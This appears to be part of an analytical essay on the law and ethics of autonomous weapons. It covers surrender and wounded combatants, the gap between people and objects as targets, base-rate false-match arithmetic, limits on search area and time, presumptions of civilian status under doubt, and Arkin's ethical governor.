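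Sometimes the person who launches a weapon can check whether the target has surrendered. If a ship's crew surrender while a torpedo is already on its way, Sparrow regards their deaths as a tragedy but not a war crime, provided they gave no sign of surrender before the launch. He is more troubled by weapons that search on their own for a long time, because nobody has checked whether the particular target has surrendered. The law forbids orders to give no quarter, meaning to leave no survivors, and sending out such a weapon may come close to giving such an order. Sparrow says that whether it comes too close depends on whether armies must protect the chance to surrender or only avoid denying it on purpose.

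### The wounded

The Protocol also protects people too wounded or sick to defend themselves, if the attacker ought to recognise their condition. They may be unable to signal anything, so Wood can't rely on a clear sign here. Instead he points out that a wound alone doesn't protect a soldier who can still fight, and that attackers are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear who can no longer fight, but the pilot of a fast aircraft firing on the same trench can't and isn't legally expected to. According to Wood, what we can expect of an autonomous weapon likewise depends on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

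This gives an odd result for the people-hunting quadcopter, which may hover as close to a wounded man as an infantryman would stand but, with a cheap camera, might learn no more than the pilot. If the standard depended only on what the sensor could detect, an army could lower its obligations by buying worse cameras. Wood would presumably say that a poor camera limits where the army may send the drone. He does say that a weapon's limits restrict its lawful uses, though he adds that a sufficiently important mission might justify using a very limited one.

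A missile in flight raises none of these questions. A tank is in between, because it remains a tank when its crew are hurt.

### The Red Cross's hardest case

Better software might solve these problems, but the ICRC is also concerned about human agency, dignity and moral responsibility, especially when a weapon targets people directly. After a meeting with outside experts in 2017, it concluded that the type of target was perhaps the most important feature of the context in which a weapon is used.

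The worry about responsibility arises because the weapon's user never chose the particular victim. Afterwards she may be able to say that he was killed because he matched the target profile, but this doesn't justify killing him in those circumstances. The ICRC thinks that giving such a justification is part of what establishes moral responsibility.

This argument applies to objects too. If a munition destroys a radar, the officer who launched it can also say only that the radar matched the target profile. The reason people are the hardest case must be that killing someone requires a justification that destroying a machine doesn't. The ICRC seems to accept the implication, since it says that its concerns might rule out anti-personnel systems altogether and might also limit anti-materiel ones, depending on the danger to human life. Weapons that attack objects can kill the people inside or nearby.

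### Duties before consequences

Amoroso and Tamburrini turn a similar thought into a decision procedure. They want to combine two families of argument against autonomous weapons. Arguments from duties and rights, such as those about dignity and responsibility, don't apply to an attack on an uninhabited communications satellite. Arguments from consequences, such as those about arms races, do cover it, but they might approve of a weapon that kills people if the overall results were good. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore propose two rules:

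- Where an argument from duties or rights applies, good consequences can't override it.
- Where none applies, consequences decide, including the effects on international peace.

The argument for the priority of duties is partly legal. Some basic norms of international law are peremptory, which means states may not set them aside for a greater good.

| System | Target | What the model requires |
|---|---|---|
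| Border sentry gun | People | A person approves each attack |
| Fire-and-forget anti-tank missile | Crewed vehicles | A person judges the targets, area and time beforehand, and can veto the strike after launch |
| Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence | Rockets | Officers set the area beforehand; no approval or veto for each interception |
| Vehicle defence against projectiles | Projectiles | In cluttered surroundings, at least a workable veto |
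| Underwater drone that trails nuclear-armed submarines | None; it reveals where they are | Possibly a ban, because it could weaken nuclear deterrence |

Iron Dome tracks a rocket and launches an interceptor only if the rocket threatens the area that officers have marked out. An operator can in principle cancel, but has only a split second to do so. Amoroso and Tamburrini still permit this, because the system doesn't target people and they expect no destabilising effects from it. Their model may forbid the underwater drone even though it kills nobody directly, so they don't treat every system aimed at objects as harmless.

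The model has two problems. Its first rule depends on the arguments behind it, so if killing by machine doesn't violate dignity, and someone is usually responsible after all, there may be no duty to put first. Even if there is such a duty, the rule is very strict. Leveringhaus thought that saving many lives could justify losing the chance of mercy, but the model would forbid a drone that hunts people unsupervised, however many civilians it saved.

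The other difficulty is that the sentry gun and the anti-tank missile both kill people, yet a human must approve each of the sentry gun's attacks and need only be able to veto the missile's. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain that a sentry gun's surroundings leave time for a decision without compromising the protection of friendly troops. That sounds like a trade-off, unless protecting one's own troops is also a duty. Even requiring only a veto would rule out the anti-tank munition in the valley, because nobody can reach the munition after launch.

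### People inside the target

Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the anti-tank missile as a weapon that kills people, although it is usually classed as anti-materiel. It isn't obvious which classification matters morally.

If what matters is whether people die, a crewed tank should count as a human target. Its crew have as much dignity as infantrymen, and an officer might have wanted to show them mercy too. Anyone who objects to the quadcopter on these grounds should also object to the anti-tank munition. But Sparrow points out that robotic tanks may look very much like crewed ones. On this view, if two tanks looked identical and only one had a crew, attacking that one would be more serious, even though neither the officer nor the software could tell them apart.

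The distinction between people and objects may depend on what the sensor detects. A tank would then count as an object, like a radar, but so might many other targets. A drone that homes in on the radar reflection of rifles detects only metal, yet it will probably kill whoever is holding the rifle. John Canning, an early influence on American policy debates about these weapons, suggested attacking the enemy's weapons instead of the people, and even imagined robots that cut up rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow doubts that this would be practical and replies that a blow strong enough to disable a tank's cannon may kill the crew.

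A weapon that hunts rifles seems much worse than one that hunts tanks, even though both destroy a weapon and kill the people using it. The best explanation seems to be that the people inside a tank are nearly always enemy soldiers taking part in the war, while a person carrying a rifle may be a farmer or a village guard. The distinction between people and objects is then mainly about how reliably the object a sensor detects indicates whether the people who will be killed are lawful targets. Lundgren and Wood come close to this view when they accept that some anti-materiel weapons are lethal by design, but say that aiming at vehicles and other platforms simplifies the moral and legal questions.

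The evidence fails with the armoured ambulance, and it also fails when a tank crew surrenders. Sparrow says crews usually signal surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the tank. He thinks a machine could plausibly learn to recognise these signs. But a munition that checks only the outline of the hull would attack anyway, so calling it anti-materiel doesn't remove the problem of surrender.

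Submarines are easier to spare when they surrender because they generally surface to do so, and the CAPTOR mine attacks only submerged ones. For aircraft, Wood says that a pilot can surrender by waggling the wings, but Sparrow says that there is no widely agreed way to surrender.

Targeting the people in a building directly may save lives compared with bombing it. Wood imagines a city command centre where five to ten civilians usually work. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A quadcopter would kill the soldiers but also three to five civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood supposes that the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths, so both attacks would be proportionate. Since the law requires attackers to choose the means that will do civilians less harm, he concludes that the army would have to use the quadcopter.

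One might object that the bomb kills a cleaner because he is in the building, while the drone picks him out and shoots him. Wood answers that the officer is attacking the command centre in either case, and that the drone only carries out a process. That answer seems too permissive, because it would let an army describe almost any drone that hunts people as aimed at the base where they are. A better answer is that the drone leaves none of the civilians worse off, since the bomb would have killed the cleaner anyway and some of his colleagues survive the drone attack. This answer holds only if the army would otherwise have dropped the bomb.

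### Defensive weapons and lethal weapons

Whether a weapon is defensive can't explain why a border sentry gun would be worse than the Phalanx, since both are defensive. The sentry gun, however, shoots people. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, South Korea's Super aEgis II can do so without approval in one of its modes, though the ICRC said in 2018 that, as far as it knew, the sentry guns in use still needed a person to authorise each attack.

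The word "defensive" doesn't reliably identify a kind of machine. The ICRC reports a warning that an army may introduce a weapon for defence and later use it to attack. Lundgren and Wood think mobility is a useful clue, since a gun fixed to one spot will mostly defend that spot. But mobility isn't conclusive, because a ship can carry its guns into another country's waters, and a long-range drone may spend the war circling its own base.

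The word "lethal" has a similar problem. Lundgren and Wood point out that a hammer can be lethal, and that high explosive can be harmless to people if soldiers use it only on empty equipment. They prefer to speak of weapons *designed* to be lethal or less lethal, because designers can seldom guarantee that nobody will die. Sparrow likewise notes that so-called non-lethal weapons can kill. A rubber bullet can kill someone if it hits the temple, and gas can suffocate someone with asthma. He concludes that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked with these weapons either.

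The UN expert group includes lethality in its definition, which covers systems that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood criticize this definition for including many weapons designed only to destroy objects, since debris may fall where people live. Read literally, it could cover an interceptor that destroys a rocket above a town if the falling debris kills someone.

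## How place and duration change what the same weapon does

A signal that reliably indicates a tank in one place may indicate a tractor in another. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars, but not reliably from bulldozers or large farm machines, and nobody can call it back after launch. Wood thinks it is permissible for an army to use the weapon where such machines are scarce, but probably not near a busy building site. The weapon is equally autonomous in both places, so if he is right, something other than autonomy makes the second use wrong.

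### Two tanks and 200 tractors

An example with invented figures shows how much the surroundings can matter. In the example, the weapon identifies as targets 95% of the tanks and 2% of the heavy civilian machines it encounters. It encounters each vehicle once and has enough warheads to attack every target it identifies.

| Setting | Tanks | Civilian machines | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are false |
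|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 20 | 2 | 19 | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| Farming district | 2 | 200 | 1.9 | 4 | 68% |
| Farming district with a tank brigade in it | 100 | 200 | 95 | 4 | 4% |

About one match in 500 is false at the front line, compared with about two in three in the farming district with two tanks. The weapon recognises tanks equally well in both places, but the farming district has 200 lookalikes. The weapon matches 95% of tanks and 2% of lookalikes, so on average it matches about two tanks and four lookalikes there. When real targets are rare compared with lookalikes, most matches can be false even though the weapon seldom mistakes any particular lookalike for a target.

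The 2% is how often a tractor will trigger an attack, but the officer needs to know what share of attacks will hit tractors. That share depends on how many tanks and tractors are in the valley, so no manufacturer can print it on a datasheet. An officer can fairly answer for an autonomous weapon's mistakes if she knows roughly how often it will make them, and for that she has to know what is in the valley as well as how the weapon performs.

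Even if engineers improved the software enough to halve the error rate to 1%, about half of the matches in the farming district would still be false. They would have to cut the rate a thousandfold, to one machine in 50,000, to make false matches as rare there as at the front. The officer can get the same improvement by sending the weapon to the front instead. And 2% is an optimistic error rate for Wood's weapon, which can't reliably tell tanks from heavy machinery. If it wrongly matched half of the machines, 5% of its matches would be false at the front and 98% in the farming district.

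An officer needs to know both the number of false matches and their share of all matches, because proportionality weighs civilian harm against military advantage. When a brigade with 100 tanks moves into the district, the share of false matches drops to 4%, but the weapon still hits four civilian machines. The extra tanks make the attack more useful but no safer for the farmers. How sure a weapon must be of a match before it may fire is a separate question.

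### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Something similar happened with the Patriot, an American air-defence system, during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to a statement by the U.S. Army (2004), Patriot batteries destroyed all nine ballistic missiles they engaged. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties in that period, so the batteries shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000, yet two of their eleven shoot-downs were mistakes. The rate is rough, because many flights never came near a battery and others may have passed several, but it shows that mistakes can make up a large share of shoot-downs even when very few friendly flights are hit.

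The army had set the system up for different conditions. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says that commanders expected heavy missile attacks, which would have justified letting the batteries work mostly on their own. Instead the coalition quickly won control of the air, and nearly everything in the sky was friendly, but the batteries kept operating as if most threats on the screen were real. SpaceNews reports that a Pentagon advisory board found it had been hard to tell missiles from aircraft in such crowded skies.

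The mix of traffic was only one of the causes. The system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly failed, and the battery that fired was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States. But these problems would have mattered less if there had been fewer friendly aircraft to misidentify.

### How mistakes accumulate

If lookalikes are spread over the ground, a weapon that searches more ground will meet more of them. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, put this into a formula for flying munitions that find their own targets:

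expected false attacks = lookalikes per square kilometre × chance that each one triggers an attack × square kilometres searched

Suppose there is one tractor for every two square kilometres and each has a 2% chance of triggering an attack. A search of 50 square kilometres then produces an average of 0.5 false attacks. In Jacques' model, if no real target ends the search first, the chance of completing it without a false attack is about 61%. For a search of 200 square kilometres, the chance falls to about 14%.

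Jacques was interested in whether the munition would find its target. Even for that purpose, he reports, earlier studies had found the false attack rate to be the most critical factor. A munition that dives into a tractor can't go on to destroy a tank. He stresses that the rate depends on the terrain as well as the sensor. It would be much lower for a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for one looking for a command van near a motorway junction.

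A single-warhead munition that searches for tanks is most dangerous to civilians when there is least reason to use it. If there are many tanks in the area, it will probably hit one early and have no further chance to make a mistake, but if the tanks have left, it keeps searching and may mistake any tractor it passes for a tank.

The formula treats the ground as a snapshot, but a munition that circles for hours will also meet machines that weren't there at launch. Take an area of ten square kilometres with five machines in it and ten more arriving every hour. If each machine still has a 2% chance of producing a match, and no tank turns up, the totals look like this:

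| Search | Machines met | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 square kilometres, one hour by day | 15 | 0.3 |
| 10 square kilometres, eight hours by day | 85 | 1.7 |
| 20 square kilometres with the same density and traffic, eight hours by day | 170 | 3.4 |
| 10 square kilometres, one hour at night, with one machine at work | 1 | 0.02 |

The table counts each machine once. A second pass over the same parked bulldozer adds less risk than the arrival of a new machine, because software that rejected the bulldozer once will probably reject it again from the same angle. This consistency can be a problem when several munitions follow one another. Jacques warns that munitions on the same path are likely to make the same mistake, and recommends sending them in from different directions.

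### Old information

These totals are correct only if the officer has forecast the traffic correctly, and her forecast gets less reliable as the search goes on. Photographs taken ten minutes before launch might show an empty valley, which is good evidence about the next ten minutes but tells her little about the afternoon. The ICRC sees a significant risk that changes on the ground will invalidate the legal judgements and precautions that a user made when activating the weapon. It says that such changes become more likely, and larger, when the area is bigger, the operation lasts longer or the situation moves faster.

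Information goes out of date at different rates. A tank that was a military objective in the morning will normally still be one in the evening. A lorry carrying troops at launch may be an ordinary civilian lorry again an hour later. The position of a combine harvester may be out of date within minutes.

A long search isn't always dangerous, because extra hours add hardly any false matches where hardly anything resembling the target can appear. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the undersea environment as an example of a place without civilians where armed forces could probably use some autonomous weapons lawfully. The ICRC likewise thinks a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon whose target profile describes a type of enemy submarine.

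While a front runs through a field, most of the vehicles heavy enough to set off an anti-tank mine there may be tanks. After the armies leave and the farmers come back, the mine works exactly as before, but nearly everything that can set it off is civilian.

### Limits on area, time and equipment

Among the limits that Wood counts as control in advance, those on area and time reduce the number of objects that the weapon could mistake for a target. In his example, an officer could keep the anti-tank weapon away from farmland, or send it at night, when tanks are still in the field but farmers have probably gone home. Such limits date back at least to a 1907 convention, which required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

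A short range or a small fuel tank limits both the area a drone can cover and how long it can operate. The advantage of these physical limits is that an officer can't remove them on a screen in a few seconds, as she could with a search area set in software.

A smaller payload, by contrast, limits the damage but does not make a match more reliable. With one warhead, the weapon can hit only one tractor instead of four, but in the farming district the chance that it will hit a tractor and not a tank is still nearly two in three. A smaller charge may also spare people nearby.

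Requiring stronger sensor evidence makes a lookalike less likely to produce a match, but it also makes the weapon miss more real targets. Suppose the officer sets a stricter requirement, and the weapon matches only 80% of tanks and 0.5% of civilian machines. In the farming district it would now produce 1.6 correct matches and one false one, so the share of false matches would fall from 68% to 38%. Wood points out that tanks on soft ground may cause so little vibration that a weapon requiring a seismic match would never fire. An officer might sensibly switch that sensor off, but she would lose a check against false matches. Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, treats the problem as a balance between hitting targets and limiting false attacks. He found that such weapons did better when the sensor's threshold and the speed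 of the search changed during a mission than when both stayed fixed.

On Wood's account of control, a soldier who sends the weapon out at night, knowing that it may still mistake a bulldozer for a tank, remains in control of it even if it makes that mistake. This seems right if the soldier knew roughly how many bulldozers were likely to be out, because he controls the odds of a mistake and would have much less control if he didn't know them.

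The ICRC holds that an attack on enemy troop carriers is indiscriminate if the user activates the weapon when she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. But Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the risk of hitting civilian machinery doesn't settle whether the attack is lawful, because destroying the enemy's armour may be critical and the autonomous weapon may be the most discriminate one available.

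Wood's position is convincing at the front line, where an army would expect about one false match in every 25 attacks. It is much less convincing in the farming district. If an officer expects two strikes in three to hit farm machinery, it is hard to argue that she is attacking tanks and that the harm to farmers is incidental.

### When the forecast is wrong

All these limits depend on someone predicting what will be inside them, and wars are hard to predict. The front may move past the search area while the weapon is still flying. Farmers might start working at night because the days have become too dangerous. The fighting can also cause traffic that the officer assumed would be absent, as families leave with their belongings on tractors. The prediction may therefore be least accurate just after an attack begins, when more munitions are on their way.

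Another worry is that commanders will extend the limits on search area and flight time. An officer who has lost contact with an enemy column has a reason to double the search area and let the weapon fly for another hour. Wood accepts that a very important mission may justify using a very limited weapon, and cites the Allied need to capture a bridge across the Rhine intact in 1945 to show how much can depend on one battle. A commander under pressure could easily believe that his own mission matters as much.

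The history of mines partly supports this worry. According to the ICRC, states agreed in 1996 on rules that included fencing and monitoring minefields and limiting how long some mines stayed active. A year later, a large majority of states decided that such restrictions were not enough for anti-personnel mines, and banned them. The episode suggests that limits on place and time are least adequate for weapons that react to people and that armies leave behind in large numbers. It doesn't show that such limits always fail, since these states didn't ban anti-vehicle mines.

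Wood can reply that these are complaints about bad uses of a weapon, and that commanders can misjudge artillery in the same way. He assumes that users act in good faith, and he acknowledges that responsible use demands narrow limits and that a weapon without them could endanger large areas. His reply is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the weapon is wrong in itself, but it is less useful to a government deciding what to buy. If officers will predictably stretch a limit they can change on a screen, the government has a reason to prefer weapons whose fuel limits how long they can operate, and to judge other weapons by how officers will probably use them. The ICRC would go further and set limits on area and duration by treaty.

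### What a person might notice

An operator who watched the weapon's video could see the tractors arriving and stop the attack. This seems to suggest that autonomy was the problem after all, and the history of a real missile seems to support that view. According to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*, the British Brimstone missile began as a Cold War "fire and forget" weapon against armoured formations. Its radar seeker is one of the models for Wood's example. Later wars involved fewer tank columns and more pickup trucks. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* reports that a school bus full of children had much the same radar signature as a pickup full of insurgents. New rules therefore required a person to watch each attack until impact. Engineers added a laser seeker to make this possible, and the modified missile entered service in 2008.

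So when the surroundings changed, the British put a human back in the loop but kept the autonomous mode. In a later datasheet, the manufacturer, MBDA (2018), still offered fire-and-forget attacks, along with a human in the loop for "restrictive rules of engagement". Similarly, Brookings reports that the US Army now requires Patriot crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles manually, but that they typically leave ballistic missiles to the automatic mode. In both cases, how much autonomy seemed acceptable depended on what else the weapon might hit.

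The invented figures suggest why. Suppose an operator stops nine in ten of the anti-tank weapon's false attacks and none of the correct ones. In the farming district with two tanks, she saves 3.6 civilian machines. At the front she saves 0.036, or about one machine in every 28 attacks. She saves a hundred times as many machines in the farming district as at the front, although she does her job equally well in both.

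This agrees with the system-and-context view and does not support the autonomy view, because the operator helps here only by noticing tractors, and a device that noticed them equally well would help just as much.

Still, autonomy matters more than the other items on the officer's list. A search boundary or a timer can only guard against what she thought of before launch, while a person watching can react to something nobody expected. The ICRC says that instructions given in advance are not enough, because the duty to take precautions continues after launch. It adds that choosing an autonomous weapon is no excuse for skipping a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If an army has two suitable munitions and can call back only one of them, it may have to use that one.

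But an operator can notice only what her time and information allow. The Patriot batteries had crews, but according to Brookings, the operator who fired at the F/A-18 approved the computer's recommendation without independently checking it. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, drew on studies of recent battles to argue that human control of the trigger would not by itself adequately protect civilians. If jamming cuts an operator's video link, she knows no more about the valley than the officer did at launch.

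An army can also get part of the benefit without any link to the weapon. It could limit each munition to a ten-minute search and require the officer to look at fresh pictures before sending the next. Every munition would be off the loop, but none would run for long on old information. A single munition with eight hours of fuel would have the same grade on the loop scale, and so would an artillery shell that lands after 30 seconds and a mine that lies in a field for 30 years. The time since someone last checked the area and the rate at which tractors enter it are better predictors of how many tractors these weapons will hit than their grade on the loop scale.

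## When a weapon must hold fire for lack of information

Suppose the anti-tank munition finds a hot, heavy vehicle half hidden by trees, and its image could show either a tank or a combine harvester. The officer limited where and when the munition could search, but she can't help identify the vehicle now. The software can either start the attack dive or keep the munition flying. Soldiers face the same choice whenever they can't tell what they are aiming at, and the law of war has rules for it.

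### What the law requires in doubt

The First Additional Protocol of 1977 contains three relevant duties:

- Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective (Article 57).
- If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one (Article 50). If they doubt whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, for military action, they must presume that it isn't (Article 52).
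- They must call off or pause an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't lawful, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive (Article 57 again).

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, which according to the ICRC include both humanitarian and military considerations.

The doubt rule for objects covers only those that normally serve civilian purposes, as Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, point out in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023). They say this leaves out means of transport. On their reading, an officer who is unsure whether a lorry is civilian need not presume that it is. She must still try to verify what it is, and if she is in doubt about the driver, she must treat him as a civilian.

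About 175 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it. Israel and Turkey, whose companies make the Harpy and the Kargu-2, have not joined. All five must still follow customary international law, the rules that arise from what states generally do and accept as binding. Distinction is one of those rules, but lawyers disagree about whether the doubt rule is. Michael Schmitt, another scholar at West Point, argues in Articles of War's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023) that the rule for persons is customary law, citing a judgment of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Nasu and Watts call the question unsettled. The United States has accepted the rule for objects in one treaty, the amended protocol on mines, which it joined in 1999, so it must follow that rule when it lays mines, the crudest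 autonomous weapons.

### The American reversal

From 2015 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, its legal guide for the armed forces, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon reversed this in July 2023. Its general counsel, Caroline Krass, announced in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that soldiers have a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The revised manual still allows soldiers to attack despite some doubt, provided they decide in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

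Under the new manual, soldiers are to start by assuming that everything around them is civilian. Nasu and Watts object that this goes further than the Protocol, whose rule applies only when there is doubt. The assumption might make soldiers hesitate when hesitation is dangerous.

That may be a fair complaint about soldiers, but the manual's version seems better suited to software. A classifier that sorts every image into "tank" or "not tank" has no category for doubt, so a rule that applies only when there is doubt would never stop it. Engineers can more easily build a weapon that holds fire by default and attacks only on positive evidence.

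Neither version specifies how much evidence is enough. In *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, published in Articles of War, a military lawyer complained that legal advisers must now tell commanders to presume a target is a civilian without being able to say what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption. Armies have used phrases such as "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty", and the British manual uses "substantial doubt", but these phrases have no numerical values.

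Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* distinguishes doubt about whether a particular wanted man is present from doubt about whether the people there are lawful targets. If they are all enemy fighters, the law allows an attack on the group even if he is probably elsewhere. Likewise, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon is always unsure which tank it will hit, but the relevant question under the Protocol is whether it will hit a tank at all.

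### A threshold for firing

A simple calculation shows what a required level of certainty would depend on. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful. Let B be the good that a correct strike does compared with holding fire, including any lives it saves, and let H be the harm that a wrongful strike does. On average, firing is worth

pB − (1 − p)H

Holding fire is worth zero on this scale, so firing is better only if

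p > H / (H + B)

If a wrongful strike is as bad as a correct one is good, the weapon should fire only when p, the probability that the strike is correct, is above 50%. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%.

In the earlier example, 99.8% of the weapon's matches at the front line were tanks, compared with 32% in the farming district. With a threshold of 90%, the weapon may fire at the front but not in the district. These results don't depend much on the exact value of H. At the front, firing would be better unless hitting a tractor was more than about 475 times as bad as destroying a tank was good. In the district, firing would be better only if hitting a tractor was less than half as bad as destroying a tank was good.

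The formula also helps explain why some precautions work. In Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that correctly identifies 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Suppose that hitting a full bus is 99 times as bad as destroying an armoured vehicle is good. If the drone is equally likely to come across any vehicle in the area, firing at anything it identifies as an armoured vehicle is worthwhile only where armoured vehicles outnumber school buses by more than ten to one.

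Trumbull suggests flying the drone at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, and programming it to stay at least 500 feet from schools. Flying at night lowers H. If the harm of hitting an empty bus only equals the benefit of destroying an armoured vehicle, one armoured vehicle for every ten buses is about enough to justify firing. Staying away from schools raises p, because the drone comes across fewer buses.

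Schmitt adds that attackers should discount a target's value for the chance that the strike fails, or succeeds but achieves little. If the warhead destroys only half of the tanks it hits, B halves and a threshold of 90% rises to about 95%. H stays the same, because a warhead that sometimes fails against armour will still wreck a tractor.

### Looking again

A munition that holds fire may be able to circle and take another picture from a different angle. Suppose this second look confirms 90% of real tanks and wrongly confirms 5% of lookalikes, but there is a one in five chance that the vehicle is gone by then. The table gives the average value of each option, counting a correct strike as 1 and a wrongful strike as −9.

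| Chance that the target is lawful | Fire now | Hold fire | Look again, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | −5.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 99.8% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.72 |

At 80% certainty, firing at once would do more harm than good, but looking again is worthwhile. At 95%, the certainty is above the 90% threshold, but looking again is still better than firing at once. With these figures, firing at once is the best option only above about 97%, so being able to check raises the certainty a weapon needs before it fires immediately.

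A second look would not be enough in the farming district, where the chance starts at 32%. A confirmed match there would be a tank about 89% of the time, just short of the threshold, so the munition would have to hold fire or look a third time.

The calculation assumes that the second look can reveal mistakes made in the first, which is unlikely if both looks are from the same angle. Waiting can also have worse consequences than losing the target. If the tank is firing on friendly troops, some of them may die while the munition circles.

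A munition with limited fuel can't wait indefinitely for better information, so its designers have to decide what it does at the end of the flight. The ICRC says that autonomous weapons which a user cannot monitor and switch off need an effective way to destroy or neutralise themselves, with a backup that deactivates them. If the munition instead dives at the best match it has found so far, it fails to hold fire and attacks on a weaker match than it required earlier in the flight.

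### Can a valuable target justify more doubt?

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold that attackers must always meet. They think a reasonable attacker considers the whole situation. Schmitt's summary in his later article is that the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. He would probably dislike putting numbers on this, but the formula gives the same relationship, since the threshold falls as B rises.

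One objection is that civilians have rights, and a wrongful killing isn't just a harm to weigh against military gains. Suppose killing a certain general would shorten the war, and the good this would do is three times the harm of killing a civilian by mistake. The formula's threshold is then 25%, so a drone could shoot a man who was 30% likely to be the general and 70% likely to be a passer-by. But a passer-by doesn't lose his right to life by looking like a general, and the benefits of killing the general don't seem to justify putting him at that risk.

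Schmitt supports his view by comparing it with the rule of proportionality, which allows more harm to civilians when the military advantage is greater. But that rule covers civilians harmed incidentally in an attack on a lawful target. The passer-by would himself be the target, and soldiers may not aim at civilians whatever the military gain. Schmitt could reply that the attacker is trying to hit the general, and that nobody could fight a war if the law required certainty.

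That reply shows only that the required certainty must be below 100%. There could still be a minimum that applies however valuable the target is, and Schmitt seems to accept one. In 2016 he, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman urged the Pentagon to presume civilian status where most of the evidence supported it, or where the officer was not "fairly confident" that the person was a lawful target. He also says an attacker has an affirmative obligation to conclude that the target is a military objective, and nobody could honestly conclude that about a man who is probably a passer-by. Even a 50% minimum would stop the weapon from firing on a match in the farming district, however important the tank was.

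A minimum level of certainty matters most when commanders are under pressure. Modirzadeh (2025) describes how some lawyers preparing for large-scale combat are trying to interpret the law more narrowly, so that it doesn't place what they consider undue limits on commanders in a fast and possibly existential war. If the required certainty depends only on the circumstances, it could fall furthest in the wars that endanger the most civilians.

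Even requiring a high probability that each match is correct doesn't fully protect civilians. If the earlier example's brigade of 100 tanks is in the farming district, the weapon passes the 90% threshold, but the risk to each farm machine is the same as before. The farmers can reasonably complain that the calculation makes the tanks a reason to expose farmers to this risk. Someone who takes their rights seriously would therefore also limit the risk to each civilian, whatever the share of correct matches.

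### Fielding, missions and strikes

An army can apply these standards when it buys the weapon, when an officer plans a mission, or when the software is about to trigger a strike. Different information is available at each point.

| Decision | Who or what makes it | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to field the weapon | Legal reviewers and buyers | Test results | Where officers will actually use it |
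| Whether to launch a mission | The officer | Maps, recent pictures and expected traffic | Which vehicle will trigger a strike |
| Whether to strike | The software | The sensor data on one vehicle | Much of what the officer knows about the area |

States party to the Protocol must review whether a new weapon would be lawful. The ICRC says the reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon would be lawful in its normal or expected uses, and the state must repeat the review if a modification changes how the weapon works. A drone whose camera can't show whether a man is wounded should fail this review if the army wants to use it to hunt people, because no setting an officer chooses later can add detail the camera doesn't record.

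Other weapons should pass the review but not be used in some places. According to the ICRC, an officer carries out an indiscriminate attack if she activates an autonomous weapon without knowing what besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it. Her ignorance is therefore a reason to refuse the mission, even if the area turns out to be empty. She can rely on the weapon to hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain only if she has good reason to think that this safeguard works where she is sending it.

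Letting the weapon itself hold fire is useful in situations nobody foresaw before launch, such as smoke over the valley or a vehicle that fits no known pattern. Its software can at least use the latest image, which the officer and the reviewers never had.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to have a weapon hold fire on legal and moral grounds. In research for the US Army in the late 2000s, he designed a piece of software called an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The software sat between the part of a robot that proposed an attack and the weapon itself.

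The governor checked each proposed attack against rules taken from the laws of war and the robot's orders. The robot could fire only if its orders called for the attack and no rule forbade it. The governor also estimated the harm to civilians and looked for a weapon or firing position that would reduce it. If it found no permissible option, it blocked the attack. Arkin tested the governor in computer simulations.

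He thought robots might eventually behave better than soldiers. They don't get angry or frightened, may have better sensors, and can combine information from many sources quickly. Most importantly for decisions under doubt, an army can let a robot take greater risks to find out what it is aiming at.

Sparrow replied that the governor doesn't solve the problem of perception. A rule against shooting civilians doesn't protect someone whose umbrella the robot mistakes for a rifle. He also thought ethics can't be reduced to a clear list of rules, because applying the rules requires understanding what people are doing and why. Whether a killing is murder, for instance, depends on intentions, rights and the wider situation.

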